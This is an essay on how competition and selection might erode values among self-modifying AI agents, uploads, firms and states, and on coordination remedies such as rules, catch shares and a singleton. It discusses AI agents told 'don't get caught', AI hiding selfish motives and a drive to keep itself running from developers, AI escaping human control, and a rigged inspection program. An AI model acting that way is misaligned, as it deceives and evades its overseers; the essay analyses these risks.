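Patient agents can postpone acting on their values only if those values survive the wait, and that depends on how each generation makes the next. Human parents and founders have limited control over what their successors want. A software agent could read and edit its own code, and test the result before adopting it. It could cut out anything that slows it down, which would remove much of the slack that now protects values that put an agent at a competitive disadvantage. But it could also copy its values without error, and selection can't erode a value if no variants without it ever arise.

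### What design does to each source of slack

A fitness valley protects a population only from rivals that would have to get worse before they got better. A designer who understands lenses can build all three parts of an eye together, so no animal has to live with one or two useless parts. Designers can't foresee everything, so they may still gain from keeping weaker versions to build on, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its archive. But they can do this in private while their best version competes.

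Design also makes small disadvantages less likely to survive by chance, because a designer can look for them directly. If a program's results vary by 10% between trials, 200,000 trials of each version will usually reveal a 0.1% difference between them, and the better version can then replace the other everywhere in one update. Some noise would remain, because a test never matches the outside world exactly.

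An update also avoids Haldane's cost of selection because it rewrites existing agents. No agent has to die or go without successors, so many changes can be made at once.

The values most at risk may be those that survive because they are attached to something useful. Concern for distant strangers may be one of them. An agent that could edit its own mind could keep the useful trait and delete the value attached to it. Assadi suggests that digital minds might lose goals that are no longer useful, much as whales lost their feet.

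Kaj Sotala made a more general argument in a comment on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014). Polar bears have thick fur because the Arctic is cold, and if it became warm, bears without thick fur would do better. Sotala suggested that many features of human nature are also responses to constraints. People may be separate individuals only because brains can't link up directly, and they may be conscious only because consciousness handles situations that habit can't. Technology that removed these constraints would turn the features into disadvantages. The consciousness example is speculative, since nobody knows what consciousness contributes to how a brain works.

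Some values persist because rival values are copied badly. Small-family values, for example, persist when children leave groups with large families. If those groups kept every child, the share of people with small families would eventually fall to zero.

Other sources of slack would remain. If singing and wood-carving are equally good for a village, a designer has no competitive reason to remove either. Redesigning a mind also doesn't shorten the distance between galaxies. But redesign may shrink many plateaus, because a designer can quickly move effort from an activity with diminishing returns to one where more effort still helps.

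### Bostrom's two scenarios

In 2004 Bostrom described two ways competition between such agents could destroy most of what people care about. Both involve uploading, or scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and each copy would start as an adult.

In one scenario, uploads learn to divide a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. An upload might first hire a module to do its accounts, then others to do its writing, and eventually let one manage its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose ground. The economy could end up consisting of modules and huge networks of modules, none of them conscious. It would be richer and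 more complex than any society today, but there would be no conscious beings to benefit from it.

Every upload in this story chooses sensibly by its own standards, so foresight about each step doesn't prevent the outcome. Bostrom accepted that modules might work best in groups about as complex as a human mind, for instance if a mathematics module had to fit a particular language module. He saw no strong reason to count on this, because the human mind's design may be best only for minds built from human neurons.

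Armstrong imagined a much better outcome from the same technology. People might extract useful parts of an uploaded mind without harming anyone and use them as unconscious workers, while humans and complete uploads owned the capital. This would differ little from owning machines today. Whether outsourcing is a disaster therefore depends partly on who owns the modules.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Play, friendship and art helped our ancestors, but in the future the fittest agents might be those that do dull, repetitive work without stopping. Rapid copying makes this more likely. If the number of uploads doubled every week, 1,000 would become more than eight billion in 23 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, so income per upload would fall until few could afford to make more copies.

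Robin Hanson described the economics of this in 1994. Suppose that running an upload costs $1 an hour and its work earns $1.05. It can take nearly 5% of its time off and still cover its costs. As new copies compete for the same jobs, the wage falls towards $1, until an upload that takes any time off goes into debt. This is much harsher than the slow decline of a value whose holders only grow more slowly.

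Leisure could survive if rested workers did better work, but employers would need to pay for much less rest if they used the short-lived copies Hanson described in *The Age of Em* (2016). These copies start a task fresh and end when they finish it. Hanson expected most uploads to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. He did not think their lives would be miserable, partly because happy people tend to work well. If he is right, happiness might survive in this world because it helps uploads work well, but long holidays would not.

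Bostrom also distinguished two ways of being outcompeted. Agents who keep consciousness and hobbies might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers but become a tiny fraction of a growing population. If a million music lovers remain while everyone else increases from a million to a trillion, their share falls from half to about one in a million, but there is as much music as before. He considered even this a disaster, because the other agents would have used up resources that could have supported far more music.

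### Does selection favour selfish AI?

People may never build uploads, but a similar argument applies to the AI systems they already build and sell. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, used Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers make many different ones, base new systems on old ones, and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks also claimed that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so he concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

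His main example is the rules companies give their AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, so it usually does better. Competitors then copy it or lose business. Companies also remove human checks to save time, and the agents that remain help build the next generation, over which people have even less influence.

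The size of the advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking the law would raise profit by 20% on one job in a hundred. An agent willing to break it gains 0.2% on average if nobody is caught. If investigators catch one offence in ten and the fine is twice the normal profit on a job, the expected gain disappears. Hendrycks could reply that a clever agent would then obey the law and do no worse than the honest one. But it would have to judge the risk correctly every time, and customers might prefer an agent they could trust.

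His use of "selfish" also makes the conclusion easier to reach. He means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it, so an AI that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, even counts helping people develop more intelligent AI as selfish if that AI happens to be harder to understand. An AI could be selfish in this sense while wanting only to help its users, so the claim that selection will give AI systems selfish motives needs further argument.

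Hendrycks stressed that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. With a new generation every day, a century would contain about 36,500 generations, and the 4.6/T rule gives slack of only 0.013% per generation. But if a value reduces its holder's growth by 1% each year, the loss per daily generation is only about 0.003%, which is within that slack. The value would decline just as fast if the agents copied themselves once a year. Short generations speed up erosion only when the value reduces an agent's growth each time it makes a copy, as it might if the agent checked every copy's values.

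Economists and biologists usually test such arguments with formal models, but *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that this one had none. Suppose, in a very simple model, that selfish versions gain 2% per generation. If developers find and withdraw 5% of them each generation, the selfish versions decline by about 3% per generation. If developers find only 1%, the selfish versions grow by about 1%. The outcome depends on how the advantage compares with the rate of detection, and nobody has measured either.

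In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich made the most detailed objection. Lewontin's conditions also hold when people breed animals, but breeders have made many dogs docile and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The result depends on who controls reproduction, so people can select for helpfulness as long as they decide which AI systems to copy. If AI systems took over their own development, they too would probably choose their successors deliberately rather than leave it to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that escaped human control and competed to copy themselves would be very dangerous, much as Hendrycks fears. Boudry defended the argument again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

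An AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. They add that natural selection would have to make each generation slightly more selfish without provoking a response from developers. Their answer is incomplete, because a little selfishness could arise without natural selection. For instance, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. Selection could then favour the versions that best hid this motive, and the detection rate in the simple model would fall over time.

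They also acknowledge that control does not guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for killing efficiently. Breeders compete too, so a company that insists on docile AI may lose customers to one that sells a more effective product. Armstrong noted that competition can still reward several qualities together. If voters reject any party that lacks a minimum of substance, parties have to provide both substance and style. Buyers who insisted on both honesty and skill would similarly protect honest AI, at least where they could recognise dishonesty.

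Boudry and Friederich pointed out that the language model GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. Programs that write their own successors now exist in research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and the system that followed it in 2026. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing which agents to build on would tend to remove a scruple that made an agent solve fewer programming problems, and would neither favor nor penalize one that made no difference. These experiments show that AI systems can supply the variation that selection needs, but not which values would succeed in a market, where buyers also care about how an agent behaves.

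### Copying values exactly

Designers could also use the same abilities to keep values as they are. Bostrom expected advanced agents to reduce copying errors to negligible levels. One method is to store several copies and go with the majority wherever they disagree. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, and errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17. An agent that stored five copies of its values, each taking up a million places, and repaired them every generation would have an error about once in 100 billion generations.

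Encryption can go further by making nearly every random change fatal to the copy that carries it, so that almost no mutants survive to compete. Bostrom credits this idea to Eric Drexler. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that evolution can build up advantages only if copies vary and copying is accurate enough to preserve what selection favours. Designers could prevent this variation in tiny replicating machines. Corporations compete and sometimes fail, but a new corporation resembles its parent too loosely for advantages to accumulate in the same way.

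Assadi adds that AI systems need not age, so they could avoid the changes in values that occur when one human generation replaces another. If their goals did drift, someone could restore them from an earlier version. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report on lock-in that institutions run by such systems could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or longer.

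But copying errors are only one way that values change. Bostrom pointed out that an agent can also change as it learns, gains new abilities or combines modules that have never worked together. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* similarly argues that although copying errors in software are easy to correct, programs can compute new code from old code and input from their surroundings. Even an exact copy of a young agent's mind may not want the same things after a thousand years of experience.

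An agent might deal with this by keeping its values in a fixed core that controls changeable parts. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* discusses the problem that something must correct the core's errors, and something else must correct the corrector. Redundant copies of the core may end this regress by checking one another, but they can only check that the core is unchanged. If the core was built to recognise happiness in human faces, perfect copies may all be equally bad at recognising it in a new kind of mind.

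As a further precaution, Bostrom suggested that an agent give a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse its latest changes. The copy can ask whether the original would have approved of them. This should work well for sudden changes, but it works less well if the agent appoints a new overseer after every small step, because each overseer may approve a small departure from the last, and these can add up to a large one.

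Exact copying can even strengthen the erosion argument, because the argument requires successors to inherit the differences between their predecessors. Suppose that 1% of agents want only to grow, and that the ratio of their numbers to everyone else's rises by 1% per generation. If all agents copy their values perfectly, those that want only to grow will make up half the population after about 460 generations. Error correction stops new agents of this kind from appearing by accident, but it preserves the ones that already exist. Bostrom thought some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, so the starting population would include such agents.

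### Whether competition keeps acting on values

The main question is whether competition would keep shaping which values dominate the world or permanently stop doing so. Perfect copying would end that influence only if no dominant agent's values put it at a competitive disadvantage. That might happen because all the dominant agents share the same values or, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, because they compete equally well whatever their values.

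The answer depends partly on whether agents try to win or try to get what they want. People who use contraception pursue their own aims at the expense of their genes. Similarly, an agent that loves music would have no reason to delete that love just to match the growth of rivals without it, since deleting it would lead to less music. Blind selection favors faster growth regardless of what the agent wants. Some agents may also edit themselves to grow faster, and the music lover can safely keep its love of music only if those agents can't overtake it. An agent could also lose a value through choices that each seemed to serve that value, as outsourcing shows.

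Another uncertainty is whether keeping values intact slows an agent down. Checking that a new design preserves them takes time, and an agent that would be content with any powerful successor can skip the check. If the check always takes a month and the economy grows by 3% a year, careful agents stay about 0.25% behind. If the economy doubles every month, they stay at half the size of their rivals. The gap would keep growing if careful agents had to forgo some upgrades entirely. Suppose ten upgrades a year each raise productivity by 5%, but careful agents can verify only eight of them. After 50 years they would be less than 1% as productive as rivals who had accepted all ten.

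Careful agents might reduce this gap by adopting designs that others had already tested, though a design that was safe for a rival's goals might not be safe for theirs. Their successors may also be easier to trust. In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that competition could favour groups of uploads copied from the same original, whose members would be willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would have less need to guard against theft or rebellion by its own members. A careless agent whose successors fight one another or turn against it may lose more by skipping the checks than it saved. The most successful agents might therefore copy themselves fairly faithfully but not perfectly, which would leave some variation for selection to act on.

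Whether self-redesign removes the slack also depends on how hard it is to find better designs. Kaznatcheev's limits on search apply to clever designers as well as to evolution, so if minds are hard to improve, agents with different designs and values may compete for a very long time. Removing one value that puts an agent at a disadvantage could still be easy, unless every change to a mind affects many of its abilities. In that case, an agent would find it harder to remove compassion without doing other damage, but also harder to check that an upgrade had left compassion intact.

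### Selection among firms and states

Larger groups could also keep competing, even if each agent's values never changed. Bostrom argued that a country might protect leisure at home by discouraging agents who never rest, but countries that cared only about output would outgrow it. Leaders who expected this might end the protection long before any rival overtook them.

Artificial managers could make this kind of selection much more effective. A company that could copy a good manager would not face the shortage of trusted managers that held back the well-run mills near Mumbai, and its new plants would closely resemble its old ones. Two of Winter's conditions for selection among firms, faithful routines and the expansion of profitable firms, would then hold far better than today.

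*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could deprive people of influence even if AI systems never try to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

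Competition drives each step in their account. A firm that keeps people in charge makes decisions more slowly and loses business, and companies then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay comfortable while losing their say over the economy's direction, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. The argument resembles the history of cave fish, which lost their eyes after sight stopped being useful. States and firms have treated people well partly because it was useful, and once it no longer is, only those that care about people for their own sake have a reason to continue.

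*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people can lose their wages and keep their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them. Owners have a competitive reason to let AI manage their money but no obvious reason to give that money away. On this view, it is more likely that a few people end up with nearly all the power than that all humans lose it. The post roughly estimates that all humans losing power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

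Legal ownership may protect people less than this suggests, because it depends on a state to enforce it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so they are a poor example of people losing control without noticing.

The critique also gives good reasons to doubt that competition would force every leader to give up power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier. If their leaders had truthful AI advisers, they would know that they were about to lose control. These reasons are weaker if many more companies catch up, or if leaders prefer advisers who tell them what they want to hear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual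 disempowerment, on the other side, assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Even if people keep all the capital, competition can change which people have it. Suppose the owners of half the capital spend 2% of their wealth each year on things they enjoy, while the other owners earn the same rate of return and reinvest everything. If their heirs do likewise, the first group's share falls to 1% in about 230 years, without anyone breaking a law. Competition can therefore select among human values even if every AI system faithfully serves its owner.

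*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar process when it presents the strongest version of the argument it criticises. About 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People who worry about where this leads use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Others gain from AI systems that partly pursue worthless goals of their own, and come to believe that this is acceptable. Sellers learn that customers prefer flattery to warnings. According to the post, people would probably have time to notice such a slow change and respond, perhaps with help from AI. They would be less likely to do so if the companies that gained had already used their wealth to shape public opinion, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

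## Keeping slack on purpose: agreements, rules and enforced limits

People who see competition eroding something they value can adopt a rule that stops anyone from gaining by giving it up, rather than relying on luck or distance to protect it. Alexander expected this kind of coordination to outlast every other protection, and it already works in settings as different as beehives and fisheries. It is much harder when nobody can punish violations, or when some competitor would rather compete than accept any agreement.

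### How a common rule removes the advantage

Suppose a town's two cotton mills both close on Sundays and each earns $10,000 a week. If only one opens on Sundays, it takes customers from the other and earns $12,000, while its rival earns $7,000. If both open, they share the same customers but pay more in wages, so each earns $9,000. The town then bans Sunday opening and fines offenders. Because inspectors miss some breaches, a mill that opens every Sunday pays an average of $3,000 a week in fines. The table gives one mill's weekly earnings.

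| What the mill does | If its rival closes | If its rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| Closes on Sundays | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Opens, with no rule | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Opens, with the fine | $9,000 | $6,000 |

Without the rule, a mill earns $2,000 more by opening, whatever its rival does, so both open and both end up poorer. The rule turns that gain into a $1,000 loss. It works because the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the $2,000 gain. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to be more than $4,000, and if they caught a tenth, more than $20,000.

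A rule that everyone obeys gives a value unlimited slack against the rivals the rule covers, because a burden that both sides bear equally doesn't change the odds. General prosperity didn't change them either, for the same reason.

Both owners would sign this rule even if neither cared about Sundays. Now suppose Sunday opening attracts new customers, so each mill earns $11,000 a week when both open. An owner who cares only about money then has no reason to agree to the rule. An owner who would give up $3,000 a week for free Sundays could pay the other $1,500 a week to close, and both would be better off by their own standards. But the payer would then have $8,500 a week to reinvest and the rival $11,500, so the value placed on free Sundays would still erode. A single payment for a permanent rule would avoid this, if the rival kept the bargain.

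### Suppressed competition among genes and insects

Natural selection has produced rules of this kind without any agreement. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank 2003) starts with chromosomes, which animals carry in pairs. Each egg or sperm gets one chromosome from every pair, normally with equal chances for both. A chromosome then can't gain at its partner's expense, so it leaves more copies only if the whole animal has more young. Some chromosomes do get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm. One that got into 90% of the sperm could spread while rare even if it cut the number of young by 30%, because 0.9 × 0.7 is 0.63, which is more than the fair share of 0.5.

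In some bees, ants and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that become males, and other workers sometimes eat these eggs. Suppose each egg they eat makes room for one of the queen's sons. If a worker's relatedness to her own sons is set at 1, her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.5 and her relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.25 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. With one mate, relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.75, so a worker does better to leave other workers' eggs alone. It falls below 0.5 when the queen has more than two mates, reaching 0.3 with ten, and selection then favours eating the eggs. Egg-eating need not make the colony more productive, though it may if workers respond by laying fewer eggs and working more.

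Frank also modelled policing that takes effort. Let r be the relatedness within a group and c the fraction of its fitness that an individual loses per unit of policing. If fighting for a larger share costs nothing in itself, members of a group without police compete with intensity 1 − r, and their fitness falls to r. A little policing then loses an individual cr and gains it r(1 − r) through the group's success, so policing spreads when

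r < 1 − c

When c is 0.2 and relatedness is 0.25, policing gains 0.19 for every 0.05 lost. At a relatedness of 0.9, it gains only 0.09 for every 0.18 lost. Close relatives restrain themselves anyway, while strangers do each other so much damage that policing is worthwhile even when it uses a lot of resources. Frank also found that the strongest or richest members should do most of the policing, because it takes a smaller fraction of what they have.

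Policing can suppress a behaviour without eliminating it. In the model from *The evolution of competition and policing*, extreme competitors can coexist with milder ones, and members who police can coexist with members who leave policing to others.

People who leave enforcement to others create a further difficulty, because they benefit from the order without helping to maintain it. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, point out that people punish cheats even in encounters that will never be repeated, although earlier models suggested that such sacrifices among non-relatives would be stable only in small groups. This may be partly because punishers lose little when cheats are rare. Suppose punishing one cheat reduces the punisher's fitness by 1%. In a group of 100 with ten cheats, the other 90 lose about 0.11% each on average, but with one cheat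 the average loss is only 0.01%. On this reasoning, enforcing a rule reduces fitness most at the beginning, before most people obey it.

### Long hours and short fishing seasons

Human competitors often lack such a rule even where most of them would gain from one. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) examines associates, the salaried lawyers who hope to become partners in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote people who will go on working hard. Suppose ten partners share equally and one bills 600 fewer hours a year than the rest, at $500 an hour. The firm loses $300,000, but the partner responsible loses only $30,000. Since partners can't directly observe an associate's taste for hard work, they judge it by the hours the associate bills. Associates who would prefer shorter days imitate the hardest workers, and everybody works too long.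 Data the researchers collected from two large firms support this account.

If only one firm shortened its hours, it would attract the lawyers its partners were trying to avoid. Limiting hours at every firm would remove that problem, but partners could no longer use long hours as evidence when they choose colleagues. They might then judge associates by something else, such as weekends spent entertaining clients, and associates could compete on that instead.

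Two firms are also a small sample, and there is another explanation for the long hours. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* argues that heavy workloads help firms discover sooner which associates will make good partners. If so, a limit on hours would delay that useful discovery. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the youngest associates in one survey would give up some salary to bill fewer hours, while most partners seemed to think their own hours were worthwhile. Either explanation could account for this split, since associates who dislike long hours are less likely to become partners. This selection also makes reform harder, because partners have the power to change the rule.

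Fisheries provide better evidence, since regulators have changed the rules in some and not in others. Where a regulator sets only a total catch and closes the season once boats have landed it, each crew has to catch fish before the others. Crews buy bigger boats than they need, and the season gets shorter. Under catch shares, each crew instead holds a right to a fixed part of the total. A crew with 2% of a 1,000-tonne catch can land its 20 tonnes in March or in October, and a faster boat doesn't entitle it to more.

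Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested whether this works by matching 39 American catch-share fisheries with 39 similar fisheries that had not adopted catch shares at the same time. They compared how the spread of the catch over the months changed in each pair. For example, if a catch-share fishery's season lengthened from two months to five while its match's lengthened from two to three, the estimated effect would be two months. On average, catch shares spread the catch over a longer season. Comparing matched fisheries helps to rule out influences common to both, such as weather or fuel prices, but regulators don't choose fisheries at random, so other differences could still affect the result.

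Where boats caught several species, some racing shifted to the less valuable ones, which crews hurried to catch to leave time for the rest. NOAA Sea Grant published critics' complaints that catch shares concentrate fishing rights in corporations at the expense of small operators and do nothing to protect fish stocks. A longer season doesn't address either complaint. Ending a race can therefore preserve safety and leisure for those who remain while doing little for a way of life that depends on small boats.

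Fishers can also manage without an outside regulator. Assadi describes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, spaced so that they wouldn't interfere with one another's fishing. They drew lots for starting places, then moved along by one each day so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. Violations were easy to detect because anyone who took the wrong place was likely to meet the fisher whose turn it was.

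### Three conditions and a lower bound

Could anything similar work for the whole of civilisation? Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Three conditions could each prevent it. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run, or separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Strong defences could also let each community ignore its rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, then

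P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi gives no probabilities, so those in the table are only illustrations.

| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Uncertain | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
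| Doubtful | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the 15% becomes 13.5%. To get the bound below 1% with equal figures in each column, someone would need to be about 78% confident that each remedy would succeed, given that the others had failed. That much confidence is hard to justify, because whatever prevents a world government, such as distrust between great powers, probably prevents other agreements too.

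The bound can still be too high, because chance, fitness plateaus and constantly changing technology might save some values even if all three conditions failed. The true probability could also be well above the bound, because each condition only makes a choice possible, and a world government might decide to let competition run.

The historical evidence on whether a world government will form is mixed. Human societies have grown from bands to empires to a connected world economy, and that trend would end in a single government if it continued, but no state has ever ruled everyone. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, so a similar acceleration might make a country that already has 15% dominant. The acceleration might instead happen in several countries at once and leave the balance between them unchanged.

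Coordination without a government has sometimes succeeded, as in the agreement to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But powerful rivals face two obstacles that the fishers of Alanya largely avoided. The first is the difficulty of committing to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land accordingly. Once the stronger country has its 60%, it can demand more. Governments could reduce this danger by depositing large sums that they would forfeit if they broke the treaty, provided that both trusted whoever held the money.

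The other obstacle is verification. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked trustworthy but could be made to give false results. The winning program secretly changed how much of a measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could then get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping its real ones. Assadi thinks future technology might make honesty easier to prove but might equally make deception easier, and he sees no basis for confidence either way.

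### AI developers try to slow down

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have met the same obstacles in 2026. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The mills' table predicts this, because a company that stops alone loses ground to the others, and only one that is well ahead can easily bear that loss.

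In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic accepted the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

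On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had since named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

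Evaluators and auditors could make breaches easier to detect, but a working rule also needs a penalty, and the accord has none that a court could impose. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps stricter laws later, which may not be enough to deter it if a few months' lead is worth billions of dollars. The accord also covers how companies control their systems but not how fast they build them, and it doesn't bind developers who haven't signed.

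### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom proposed a more general remedy, which was to let competition continue but change what it rewards. He imagined a world where minds that outsource everything outgrow those that keep consciousness and hobbies. A government could ban outsourcing, but it would lose the benefits where outsourcing is most useful. He preferred taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind people want to preserve.

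A small tax could be enough to keep agents who rest from losing their share of wealth. Suppose agents who never rest increase their wealth by 3% a year and those who take time off by 2%, and that each group has half the total. A yearly tax of 0.5% on the first group's wealth, paid to the second, would let both grow by 2.5% and keep their shares equal. If the agents who rest had only a tenth of the wealth, a tax of 0.1% would preserve their share.

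Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that people who care about such minds could just pay for them. Ruthless agents might steal from gentler ones, or use their wealth to obtain favourable laws. People's successors might stop caring. Those who still care may leave the expense to others, because if a million people want music to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution makes hardly any difference.

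Bostrom argued that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. In the example, the taxed economy as a whole grows by 2.5% a year, while a neighbour whose citizens never rested would grow by 3%. If the two started equal, the taxed economy would fall to 1% of their combined wealth in about 920 years.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone follows and helps enforce. A singleton could leave most of life alone and act only when something threatened its basic rules. Because orders would take so long to cross space, Bostrom suggested giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass that desire on. He also suggested postponing settlement until the technology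 for this was reliable. The plan therefore depends on values being copied faithfully, and doubt about such copying is also what made long-term altruism so uncertain.

### Bargains between people with different values

A singleton doesn't require everyone to want the same things. *Convergence and Compromise* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) examines how people with different moral views might trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes this galaxy and the minority takes all the others, both get nearly everything they want.

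Groups with different values can also share resources instead of dividing them. For example, one group might care only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they divide the resources equally, each achieves half of what it could with all of them. If they instead use all the resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise, at 80% of the best possible level of each, both groups achieve 80%.

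The gains from trade are much smaller when both groups always want more resources and have precise, incompatible ideas about how to use them. Similar views can make this worse. Two people who want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that carrying out even a few threats could outweigh the gains from trade, especially if terrible things take fewer resources to create than good ones, or matter more than good ones do. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Some groups might not agree to a law against threats, because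 they would expect to gain from making them.

Such a bargain protects a value only as long as both sides keep to it. After the two sides divide the galaxies, the majority's neighbours might grow powerful enough to take the Milky Way too. Forethought expects advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. Without them, the parties would need a common enforcer or strong defences, so Assadi's conditions would apply again.

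### Rivals who refuse

Some competitors may never sign an agreement. If its members grow 1% a year more slowly than outsiders, a coalition that starts with 90% of all resources will hold only half of them after about 220 years. Starting with 99%, it takes about 460 years, and with 99.99%, about 920. Recruiting nearly everyone therefore only delays the decline unless members also act against outsiders. For instance, members could refuse to trade with outsiders, which would work if outsiders lose more than 1% a year without that trade.

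Agents with locust-like values are the extreme case, since no treaty would attract them. Carlsmith concludes that others would have to prevent such agents from arising or stop them from growing powerful. This might mean limits on reproduction, space settlement, military power or even technical progress. Carlsmith finds the prospect frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

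A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except the locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if the dangerous range were that narrow, but said people would still have to check for other ways good values might be at a disadvantage. Locusts would also be hard to identify, because a clever one would behave like everybody else until nobody could stop it, and a patient altruist might do the same. Inspectors would probably have to control actions, such as launching probes, instead of judging what each agent wanted.

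He also doubts that such control would be stable. Selection could continue inside the organisation meant to stop it, because officials who want power for its own sake may be the most likely to be promoted. Freezing society would prevent some of this, but it would also end the learning and experimentation that many people value.

### Tyranny and decay

A power strong enough to stop competition everywhere could also do great harm. Bostrom himself warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explained that such a regime might last because its rulers and subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. It could also stagnate without falling behind anyone, and a rule against all change is easier to follow than one that permits only harmless changes.

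Robin Hanson worries that a world government would decay. Organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to deteriorate with age, and competition normally replaces the worst of them. A world government would have no rivals to replace it. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. Assadi adds that even a million years of unity would be a tiny fraction of the time for which Earth can support life, and competition could determine what happens in the rest.

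Decay might end a tyrannical government, but the government could oppress its subjects for thousands of years first, and its collapse could leave them with neither good institutions nor practice at competing.

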